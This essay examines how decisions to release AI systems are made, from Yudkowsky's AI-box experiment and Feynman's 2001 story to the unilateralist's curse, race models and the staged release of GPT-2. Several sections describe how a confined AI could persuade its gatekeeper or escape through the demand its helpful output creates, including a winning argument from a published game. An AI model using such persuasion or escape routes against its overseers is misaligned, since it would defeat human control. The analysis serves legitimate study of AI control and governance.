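# Who decides to release an AI: one gatekeeper, or companies, markets and users

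## The AI-box experiment and its single gatekeeper

An AI box is an arrangement that lets an AI affect the world only through a narrow channel, typically text that a person reads. The gatekeeper is whoever can release the AI or keep it confined. The AI-box experiment is a game for two people, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit, first ran it in March 2002. He wanted to settle a dispute over whether an AI far smarter than people could persuade a determined person, through text alone, to release it.

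The game leaves the decision to one person, whose only reason to say yes is what the AI says. Companies that now build AI systems decide on release under pressure from rivals, investors, staff and customers, and users then decide how much access to give those systems. It is far from clear whether a result about a single gatekeeper applies to these companies and users, and that depends a good deal on the game's rules.

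### The claim under test

The experiment was a response to a proposal to build an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communication line to its programmers, and let it out only when they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky's standard reply was that humans are not secure, and that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any person, would convince them to let it out. His opponents answered that they could always say no. Yudkowsky wrote on SL4, the mailing list where they argued, that people kept telling him they could not imagine anything even such an AI could say to change their minds, and that the experiment was meant to show them they were wrong.

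The experiment tests a narrow claim, and a single release refutes it for the gatekeeper who made it. The AI's side is at a large disadvantage because a human plays it. If a person can persuade the gatekeeper, a much cleverer AI presumably can too, but a human player's failure is weak evidence of what such an AI could do. Colin Hales, another member of the list, objected that an AI able to argue its way past its jailer would never have been confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory.

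### The rules, and what each one leaves out

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced a written protocol on 6 July 2002, after he had played two games. The players in those games had agreed only to secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He says he voluntarily kept to the AI player's rules in both, and wished he had thought of specifying the gatekeeper's rules earlier. The protocol is therefore a guide to later games and only partly a record of the famous first two.

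The gatekeeper has to talk to the AI for an agreed minimum of two hours, and the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. Yudkowsky said his second game lasted around four hours. The gatekeeper may not turn away to listen to music, or threaten to destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom. Because the gatekeeper has to listen, the game tests how argument affects someone who is paying attention. It also rules out a real gatekeeper's easiest defense, which is to stop reading.

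A second group of rules gives the gatekeeper "sole power over the decision". The single gatekeeper may ask the AI to answer "advice" from imaginary friends but may not make it face a simulated committee, and the player may not consult real friends. Everyone else involved accepts the gatekeeper's right to release the AI, and the gatekeeper has the physical means to do so. Yudkowsky was excluding cases such as a night janitor with a cellphone, whom a real AI might well persuade if security were lax. The rules therefore leave only one person's resistance to persuasion. Colleagues, superiors and the law play no part, and nobody else can let the AI out while the gatekeeper is still refusing.

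The only real money allowed is a "handicap", a small sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. Within the fiction the AI may promise anything, but the person playing it may not bribe or threaten the person playing the gatekeeper. Without this rule, a release might show only that the gatekeeper could be bribed. But the rule also means the game leaves out demand, the pressure for release from people who want to use a system or profit from it, which writers were discussing as early as 2001 and 2003.

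The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to a different question does not count. Neither does producing output that would free a real AI. For example, the gatekeeper can accept the blueprint of a nanomanufacturing device, or allow an internet connection supposedly for input only, without losing, even though Yudkowsky concedes that a real AI could obviously use either to escape. This rule limits the experiment to persuasion. But people build an AI to use what it produces, so a real gatekeeper would accept its output every day, and the protocol counts that as a win for the gatekeeper.

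Finally, the AI player supplies the result of every test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can provide one and both players treat it as real. If the gatekeeper inspects the source code, the AI player says what the inspection finds. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can simply say that the week has passed. So the gatekeeper can't check anything independently or gain from delay, and testing and delay are much of what a careful organization would rely on.

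The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The gatekeeper also has the last word on disputes about the rules and must announce the release personally. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI player therefore cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. When Anders Sandberg (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, suggested running the experiment as a role-playing scenario, Yudkowsky replied that role-players want both sides to have a chance, whereas here it would have been a perfectly good answer if the AI had no chance of winning.

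### The games

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell with a handicap of $10, and Russell let him out. In July David McFadzean also let him out, this time with a handicap of $20.

*Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, October 2008) describes three more games. People had begun offering Yudkowsky sums such as $5,000, which they would pay if they gave in as gatekeeper, whereas in 2002 the AI player had paid for failing. He checked that his opponents could afford to lose the money, won the first game, lost the next two and stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

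Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. Both the stake and the kind of gatekeeper changed in the later games. He says the later opponents were merely curious and did not seem sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. His two losses may be a sign that people hold out once they have something to lose by releasing the AI, but five games are too few to separate the effect of the stake from that of the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

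Others have tried since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the player Tuxedage (2013) reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, having lost as the AI earlier that year. Under Tuxedage's rules, the gatekeeper could no longer type "k" after every message or browse other sites during play. Even so, Tuxedage thought gatekeepers should win by default and called AI victories the exception. The defeated gatekeeper, SoundLogic, later disowned the decision to release the AI and described the experience as something like a "phase" that the AI player had induced. That effect falls short of a lasting change of mind, but a real AI would need it to last only until the gatekeeper released it.

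The most informative game is one whose players agreed to publish it. In pinkgothic (2015), *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, the gatekeeper began by giving the AI a 0% chance. The AI player argued that confining a thinking being in near-total sensory deprivation was cruel and would degrade its mind. The next argument seems to have been decisive. The AI player said that the staff could always restore a fresh copy from backup, so perhaps they had already done so, and the AI was living through the same imprisonment again without remembering it. The gatekeeper ran out of answers and released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the deadline, without having checked the clock.

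A third party who reviewed that game accepted the win but questioned the set-up. Before play began, the AI player had proposed that the gatekeeper was head of the project, with a competent staff who completely trusted the gatekeeper's judgment. The reviewer worried that this implied the engineers had built the system properly. It also meant the gatekeeper decided alone, because everyone who might have objected had already deferred. pinkgothic said afterwards that the person who played the gatekeeper would make a great one in real life, with time to step away and consult other people.

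### What secrecy does to the evidence

That log is rare because the protocol forbids both players from revealing anything but the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that people who read a transcript would say they would not have fallen for that particular argument, and would go on believing they were immune. His reason is fair, since a transcript shows what worked on one person, and an AI player would try something else on another. His only hint about his method, in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, is that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

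As a result, outsiders have only the players' word for what happened. Ron Garret, who played the AI himself and lost, objected that nobody could rule out that a gatekeeper had simply agreed to announce a release. Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay suggested that, without any such agreement, the AI player might have argued that a reported release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, so the gatekeeper should concede for the good of the world. They disagreed about whether this would break the rule against real-world considerations. Such a win would show that the gatekeeper could be persuaded, but the argument would be of little use to a real AI in a box.

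Hal Finney, also on SL4, questioned how committed the first gatekeepers had been. He proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and supply reasons for keeping the AI in, and Yudkowsky said he would suggest it next time. For Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic, a reader with access to the logs confirmed that both players had followed the rules. Most reported games lack even this basic check.

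Selective reporting is another problem. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch described losing to a housemate. One commenter replied that they had won easily as gatekeeper but never written it up. People expect the gatekeeper to win, so a win makes a dull post. The AI is therefore probably released in a larger share of published games than of all games played, though nobody knows how much larger.

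Together, the reports support Yudkowsky's claim, since some people who felt sure that no words could move them gave in to a human within a few hours. The reports don't show how often this would happen, or whether it would happen to someone who believed the danger was real. One of datawitch's critics objected that the gatekeeper knew there was no malign superintelligence on the other end. datawitch answered that the game also makes the gatekeeper's task easier, because the player has to resist a person for two hours, while a real gatekeeper would have to resist a superior mind as a full-time job. Both points are right, but we can't tell from the game which difference matters more.

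### Variants that Yudkowsky proposed but did not run

The protocol ends with a list of harder cases that Yudkowsky said he did not have time for. In one, the AI must convince all or a majority of a committee. A simpler version has one player simulate the committee. In another, the gatekeeper can physically free the AI but has no right to do so. The most elaborate case has several gatekeepers, each able to free the AI alone but entitled to do so only when they act together. The AI may talk to any of them in secret, and that gatekeeper may report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. Yudkowsky also suggested letting the AI win with a Trojan horse, a gift that frees it once a gatekeeper accepts it. An outside judge would rule on whether that had happened.

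The number of gatekeepers matters less than how their choices combine. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI can persuade one gatekeeper in ten to release it, and that five gatekeepers decide independently. The AI gets out about once in 100,000 attempts if all five must agree, and about 41 times in 100 if one is enough. Real gatekeepers would not be independent, since they talk to one another and an argument that works on one may work on another, but the gap is enormous. Yudkowsky's most elaborate variant fits neither case neatly, because it officially requires unanimity but any one person can break that rule.

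Prison guards are a rough comparison for a gatekeeper who has no authority to release the AI. In the thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a user called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's suggestion that real prisoners are a counterexample to the experiment, since many of them presumably argue for their release. However, a guard can open the door but has no right to free anyone, and the experiment's protocol doesn't cover that case. If guards mostly resist, the institution around them may explain it as much as their strength of mind does.

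### From one release to several

datawitch noted that in real life nobody even tries to use AI boxes, and that OpenAI and Google had given their systems internet access within months of launching them. Another commenter in the same discussion, who was defending the game's relevance to AI safety, argued that people at these companies still read a model's output before approving it for contact with the world, and that they too might overrate their resistance to persuasion. Approval of this kind is the nearest thing in industry to the gatekeeper's choice, but it does not happen only once. "Out of the box" is a single event in the game and a series of steps in practice.

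The steps differ in who can use the model and who holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. In internal deployment, a company uses a model for its own work, before or without offering it to anyone outside. With limited access, the company offers the model only to selected partners or vetted customers. In a general release, it offers the model to the public through an app or a paid interface and keeps the weights. In an open-weights release, it publishes the weights for anyone to download. The company can withdraw the model in the first three cases by shutting off access, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

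## Early arguments that release would not need persuasion

On 15 June 2001, nine months before Yudkowsky played his first AI-box game, another member of the SL4 mailing list, Carl Feynman, posted a story in which an AI is released without ever arguing for its freedom. He was replying to Jimmy Wales, who had imagined visiting a superintelligent AI in its box when nobody was sure whether it was friendly. Wales would go in for 30 minutes without a key, so the AI could not get out by winning him over, and he would threaten to shoot its processor.

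Feynman replied that a box is easy to keep shut if the aim is never to open it. But an effective jail for an AI also has to allow for its release, so someone must be able to open the box and decide when to do so. His story is about what happens to that decision when visitors keep coming out better off.

### An AI that never asks to leave

The first visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that reunites her with her estranged husband. The third brings back a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The fourth returns with spiritual insights and founds a mass movement on them, and the fifth brings the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks anyone to let it out and never seems anything but "very, very nice".

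Outside, each of them asks for more. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI is allowed to run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to become a telephone marriage counselor so that it can help other couples too. The mathematician asks only to correspond with it. The leader of the new movement says that his followers demand personal counseling and will hold a peaceful vigil on the gatekeeper's lawn until they get it. The pharmacologist asks for a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and a supply of mentally ill patients so that the AI can develop more drugs.

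Feynman asks who might let the AI loose if the gatekeeper says no, and names the board of directors, a system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape, the crowd on the lawn and the government. He does not explain how each would do it, but a board could overrule or replace an employee, and an administrator with a copy could act without anyone's permission. A crowd could use force, and a government could use the law. Yudkowsky's protocol later excluded all four by giving the gatekeeper sole power over the decision.

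In Feynman's ending, the AI controls billions of dollars and has the trust of thousands of people, a worldwide reputation for wisdom, an organized following and a group of patients whose brains it has rebuilt. He thought this was fine as long as the AI stayed nice, but saw nothing anyone could do if it didn't. "No jail can hold an SI [superintelligence] for long", he concluded, once it is clever enough that people outside really want to talk to it. His remedy was to build the AI to be friendly from the start.

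Feynman pointed out that his story needs "no spooky mental control of humans". He believed such control was possible, but some people on the list did not, and the example was stronger without it. The AI influences its visitors through its advice, but it does not talk any of them into wanting its release. They want that because the advice was good, and the gatekeeper gives in to them without having to exchange a word with the AI. An AI planning its escape would help its visitors just as a friendly one would, so the good deeds that create this demand for release are very little evidence that release is safe.

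Feynman wrote the story to favor the AI. Every visitor gains something enormous and nobody is harmed or becomes suspicious, so the story shows one way an AI could get out, but not how likely that is. A firm gatekeeper might also meet part of the demand while keeping the AI in the box, because the mathematician could get his theorems by letter. Even so, the story has no clear moment of release. Each request is for a little more access for a good purpose, and each one granted adds people who would be upset to lose that access.

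### Who would own the box

Feynman mentioned a board but did not otherwise say who his gatekeeper worked for. Two years later, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) argued that the owner would matter more than the researchers. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute's published plans for building a friendly AI. The institute had predicted in one document that any regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable", and had relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make an AI friendly.

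Hibbard thought this trusted far too much in good intentions. Individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them would want their AI to serve everyone. However, their work would end up with wealthy organizations, which would read it in the public domain, fund it or buy it. Governments might seize it and forbid publication, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, which individual researchers would not have. The owners of these computers would also set the AIs' values, and he expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power.

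Hibbard added that the dangerous AIs would be "the ones capable of developing close personal relations with huge numbers of people", and that wealthy organizations would operate them. He did not explain how such relations would do harm, but the claim makes sense when read alongside Feynman's story. Feynman's AI sees one visitor at a time and wins thousands of friends through the few who come out. An AI that already has personal relations with huge numbers of people doesn't need go-betweens. The organization that could restrict it also earns money from those relations, so the gatekeeper in Hibbard's account wants to say yes from the start.

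Hibbard called for a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules, much as governments already regulate cars, household chemicals and pollution. He drafted such a regulation at the Singularity Institute's request. The weak point of his proposal is that it relies on the public to defend its own interests through politics. If the public has close relations with the AI, it may take the AI's side, and Feynman's crowd on the lawn is also a political movement. Hibbard was right that large organizations would own the most powerful systems, but his critique does not address whether their users would want those systems restrained.

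### Acting through whoever follows the advice

Feynman and Hibbard described forces that would open the box. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the box hardly matters, because the owners have to open some channel to get any benefit from the AI. Anyone can make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen meters of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI is "safe but useless", because it cannot cure cancer or invent anything. A request to invent a new technology already opens a very wide channel.

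They then suppose that the AI may talk to only one person, Alice. The owners hope that she will get new technology from it. To do so, she has to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, because people who understood every step could have managed without the AI. When she orders the parts, mixes the chemicals and runs the code, the AI is acting outside its box through her.

The Alice argument does not depend on manipulation, though people often read it that way. Yudkowsky and Soares do think a clever enough AI could probably manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. But Alice can be impossible to persuade, keep the door locked and still build what the AI designed. Accepting a blueprint, which counted as a win for the gatekeeper in the AI-box game, is the whole problem in the Alice argument.

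How far the argument applies depends on how well Alice can check what she is given. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to studying a machine built by aliens who have strong reasons to trick you. The comparison fits some of the gifts in Feynman's story better than others. Mathematicians can check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis line by line without trusting its author. A clinical trial would show whether the schizophrenia pill works, though it might miss a rare or delayed effect. Nobody can do much to test spiritual insights that move thousands of people.

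Some people in these early debates thought a restricted AI would be well worth having. James Rogers, whom Dan Fabulich quoted in an October 2000 email, had seen no convincing argument that people could not control an AI's growth, since it has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else. He proposed hard limits on its computing resources until better safeguards were ready, and said that an AI held below its potential would still be extraordinarily useful. His proposal treats safety and usefulness as matters of degree, rather than as a choice between "safe but useless" and useful but unsafe. An owner could, for example, accept only proofs and other results that people can verify. This would be difficult commercially, because the owner would be turning down most of what customers want from an AI, including nearly everything Feynman's visitors asked for.

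### Whether anyone tried to use a box

Yudkowsky and Soares add that this debate has become "rather quaint". Fifteen years earlier, skeptics had told them that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. They now write that laboratories make every effort to connect their AIs to the internet and let them run arbitrary code, while smaller developers attach each new model to every tool they can find. They say this happens because an AI that can read a customer's email and search the web earns more than one that cannot, and because a company that held back would leave the future to a more reckless one.

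Yudkowsky and Soares concede that laboratories sometimes limit what an AI's code can do, though people sometimes shorten their account to the claim that laboratories never tried to box their systems. They say that these limits "are regularly broken", but the research they cite is about people breaking in. In one study from 2024, researchers built an attack that let an outsider obtain a GPT-4 user's chat history. In another, researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models, 19 of which allowed an attacker to run code remotely. The studies show that the protections were weak, which would matter if an AI tried to get out, but no AI in them was trying to.

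Some readers of the same debates blame the people who argued against boxes. Lone Pine, a forum user commenting on the essay *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, told the history as a short comedy. In it, Yudkowsky warns that AI will kill everyone, and optimists propose a box. He convinces them that it won't work, so in the 2020s they don't bother with one, and the AI safety community is shocked. Lone Pine agreed that Yudkowsky had been right about boxes, but complained that nobody had told the companies to use one anyway. Lone Pine thought that if safety researchers had pushed hard for it, OpenAI might have connected its models to the internet a year or two later, or put it off indefinitely, but admitted that "we cannot know".

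The early messages offer some support for this. In his reply to Colin Hales, Yudkowsky called larger boxes "moot" if one could show that humans cannot keep the AI in. That is true of a box meant to hold a superintelligence forever, but not necessarily of one meant to hold a weaker system for a year while people study it. Another commenter in the discussion of GPT-4 had suggested training an AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, keeping it in a sealed test environment and selling only products that people had checked. Safety researchers had answered that the plan would fail against the most capable systems. By the commenter's account, some of them later decided it looked reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

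One participant in a similar discussion disputed the history. The participant said safety researchers broadly agreed that a box could not hold an AI for long as capabilities improved, but had never agreed that boxing was pointless, because a good box might gain them months or even years.

The charge also assumes that these writers had a lot of influence over companies that had their own reasons to release. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* points out that developers with paid access to GPT-4 could already build it into any program, including programs that fed its output back to it in a loop. OpenAI's plug-ins, which connected it to other services, mostly made this easier. A box would have had to restrict those developers too, and OpenAI's business was selling them access. Stronger advocacy might have delayed some products, but it seems unlikely that it would have removed the demand for them.

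### How the number of deciders changes the outcome

Four others besides Feynman's gatekeeper might have made the decision. As a real system succeeds, more people become able to approve the release of it or one like it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that much technical safety research had studied a single AI serving a single person or group, and describes how that arrangement breaks down. The creators may disagree about how to use the system. They have economic reasons to copy it and sell the copies, and other research groups that see what it can do have reasons to build their own.

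An AI is more likely to be released when more people can each decide to release it, even if all of them are careful and honest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They describe a group whose members can each take some step alone and want to take it only if it serves the common good, but whose estimates of its value all contain some error. If the step is in fact harmful, a member who overestimates its value by enough will still take it, and larger groups are more likely to contain such a member. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought it harmless, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

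In their model, the step has a true value, and each person's estimate is that value plus a random error. Suppose that releasing an AI has a value of −1, meaning it does more harm than good. Each decider's error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each favors release if their estimate is above zero. A single gatekeeper would therefore mistakenly release the AI only if their error were greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%.

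Suppose there are five deciders, each with an 84% chance of getting the answer right, and their errors are independent. Under an any-one rule, where one decider is enough to release the AI, it stays in only if all five are right. The chance of that is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the chance of release is 58%. With the same five deciders, the chance of release falls to 3% under a majority vote and to 0.01% under a unanimity rule, where all five must choose release. With 20 deciders and the any-one rule, it is 97%.

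However, the unanimity rule can also block good releases. If release is worth +1, each decider wrongly opposes it 16% of the time, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. A majority vote handles both good and bad releases well, and approves this good one 97% of the time. Unanimity makes sense when a wrong release is much worse than a wrong refusal, such as when deciding whether to publish a dangerous model's weights.

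### When one AI or one market reaches all of them

These figures assume that the deciders' errors are independent, so knowing one decider's error does not help predict another's. This assumption fails for deciders who have all talked to the same AI, and for companies that answer to the same investors and customers. The table shows the chance of a harmful release by five deciders in the same model, depending on how much of their error they share. In the middle column, half of the variance in each decider's error comes from a common source and the rest is specific to that decider.

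| Rule for the five deciders | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 1.5% | 16% |

The more the deciders share their errors, the more they behave like one person, and a committee of five that makes identical errors is no safer than a single gatekeeper. Shared errors help a little under the any-one rule, because fewer people hold an outlying opinion. But they greatly weaken the unanimity rule, which is about 150 times less reliable when only half of the variance is shared.

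The table still overstates the protection a committee gives, because it assumes that the shared error is as likely to favor caution as release. An AI that wanted to get out would push every decider toward release. Suppose it raises each person's estimate by 1, while their remaining errors stay independent. Each person then favors release half the time. The chance of release becomes 97% if any one person can release the AI, 50% with a majority vote and 3% if all must agree.

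Demand can affect a release decision in the same way as persuasion by the AI. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a company also gains revenue and standing from a release. If the company gives that private gain as much weight as one unit of public benefit, it decides as it would if the AI had persuaded it to raise its estimate of the public benefit by one unit. Demand also affects all the companies at once, even if none of their directors has ever spoken to the AI.

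### Ways to lift the curse, and doubts about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a position become less willing to act alone. They can follow it by sharing information first. If the five deciders in the example averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would release the harmful AI only about 1% of the time. Without communicating, each decider can instead ask what the evidence would look like if everyone else had already decided against release, and so require a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, the best threshold rises from zero for one decider to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four deciders using that threshold, the chance of releasing the AI worth −1 falls from about 50% to 9%, while an AI worth +1 is still released 94% of the time.

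A third way is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take the step leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but decided that the step was a bad idea. For AI, a vote among companies with a system ready to release would include only those that thought it worth building. The people a release would affect would have no say either. A vote could also include a member who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

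History gives some reason to doubt the whole proposal. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse happened to correct for it. Neither reply settles the historical question, but leaking a document and releasing an AI carry different kinds of risk, and the history of mavericks is reassuring only for steps whose worst result people can survive and learn from.

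Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model and asks where it applies. He thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. Society even depends on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. The curse is serious where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong says future AI would fall into all three categories.

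Armstrong also comes close to Feynman's point. A large technology company can give a product to a great many people at once. If the product is very popular but harms a large class of people, governments are unlikely to be able to regulate it away afterwards, because its users would oppose this. The product would then lack the later safeguards that protect patients from a bad drug. Armstrong concludes that large companies should not rely on their first judgment of whether a release is worthwhile, while smaller ones have less need to worry because governments can more easily restrict their products later.

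### When deciders are also competitors

Competition can produce a bad release even when everyone knows the risk exactly, unlike the unilateralist's curse, which comes from honest mistakes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no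 team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and μ is the importance of capability, which sets the top of the range from which each team's capability is drawn. With *e* and μ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If the five teams halve their enmity, it falls to 60%. Each team cuts its precautions because the others would otherwise win, not because it has misjudged anything or been persuaded by the AI.

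In most cases, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ set at 2, both teams choose complete safety if nobody knows anything about capabilities. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. However, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against a large field. At low levels of enmity, knowing everything can also be safer than knowing only one's own capability. Still, the main result raises a difficulty for Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy, sharing information. It helps people who want the same thing and disagree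 about the facts, but rivals may use the same information to decide how much safety to give up.

The two problems can also combine. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to human-level AI and finds that participants who fear catastrophe more are readier to move first, provided they trust their own safety work more than their rivals'. Those most worried about AI may therefore race hardest, each sincerely believing that the others would be more careless, though they cannot all be right.

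*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that must choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, based on expert surveys. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, the only stable outcome may be a race, or both sides may find it rational to pause. In another case, only the leader pauses, because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. A leader can do this only while its rivals are some way from having the same system.

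## GPT-2, LLaMA and open weights: when others can release the same thing

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it. This broke with custom, since AI researchers usually put a finished model online with the paper that describes it. OpenAI controlled its own copy, but other groups could train a very similar model and decide for themselves whether to release it.

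### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a few opening lines, it could continue for a page or more in prose that mostly made sense. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abusive posts at scale. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code.

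*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews, reconstructs how OpenAI reached this decision. Staff had been playing with GPT-2 during 2018, and some urged colleagues not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, a senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron used the model in an airport to write fake news about Brexit. He shared samples with colleagues, who became more alarmed. The samples helped change the deciders' minds in favor of withholding the model. They treated its output as evidence of what other people could do with it, whereas in the AI-box game the AI tries to persuade its gatekeeper directly.

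OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron said it also wanted to make a symbolic gesture, so that researchers would get used to withholding models before it really mattered. Competition with Google was also a motive. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to publish in the ordinary way, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

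Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Some saw GPT-2 as a small step beyond existing models and took the talk of danger as a bid for scientific credit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up is itself risky.

OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-2 announcement that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications.

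### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions with a pause after each to study the effects. The version from February had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI published one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It also shared the larger versions early with four outside research groups, under contracts that barred them from passing the models on.

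OpenAI openly took demand and competition into account from an early stage. When deciding on the May release, it considered how easily people could misuse that version, how soon others might publish an equivalent and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses.

The partners' findings were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes Cornell research in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better samples for these tests, as a propagandist would. By November, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. But another partner had shown that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their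 cause. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know of every threat. It said that others had published larger models since August, but that it was completing the release as planned so that future developers would have a full example to learn from. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

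### What the other groups did with their copies

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. Two days later, two students at Brown University published one.

Several companies had held back until then. Hugging Face, which was developing a conversational AI, had trained its own GPT-2 model and said it would not release a larger one before OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that releasing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed from heavily. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI overstated the danger of fake news but followed its lead out of respect. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published only the code. Cameron attributed this to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane argues that companies could coordinate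 more easily than universities because they review papers before publication and can forbid their staff to publish.

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and at first shared the largest version only with researchers who asked for it. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought OpenAI was doing harm by keeping researchers from studying its model and finding defenses. But he didn't publish the largest Grover at first because he had heard that other researchers would object. When researchers asked for it, he looked up their names on Google and then emailed it to them. His team published all the training code right away, and the largest model in September, after others had released similar ones.

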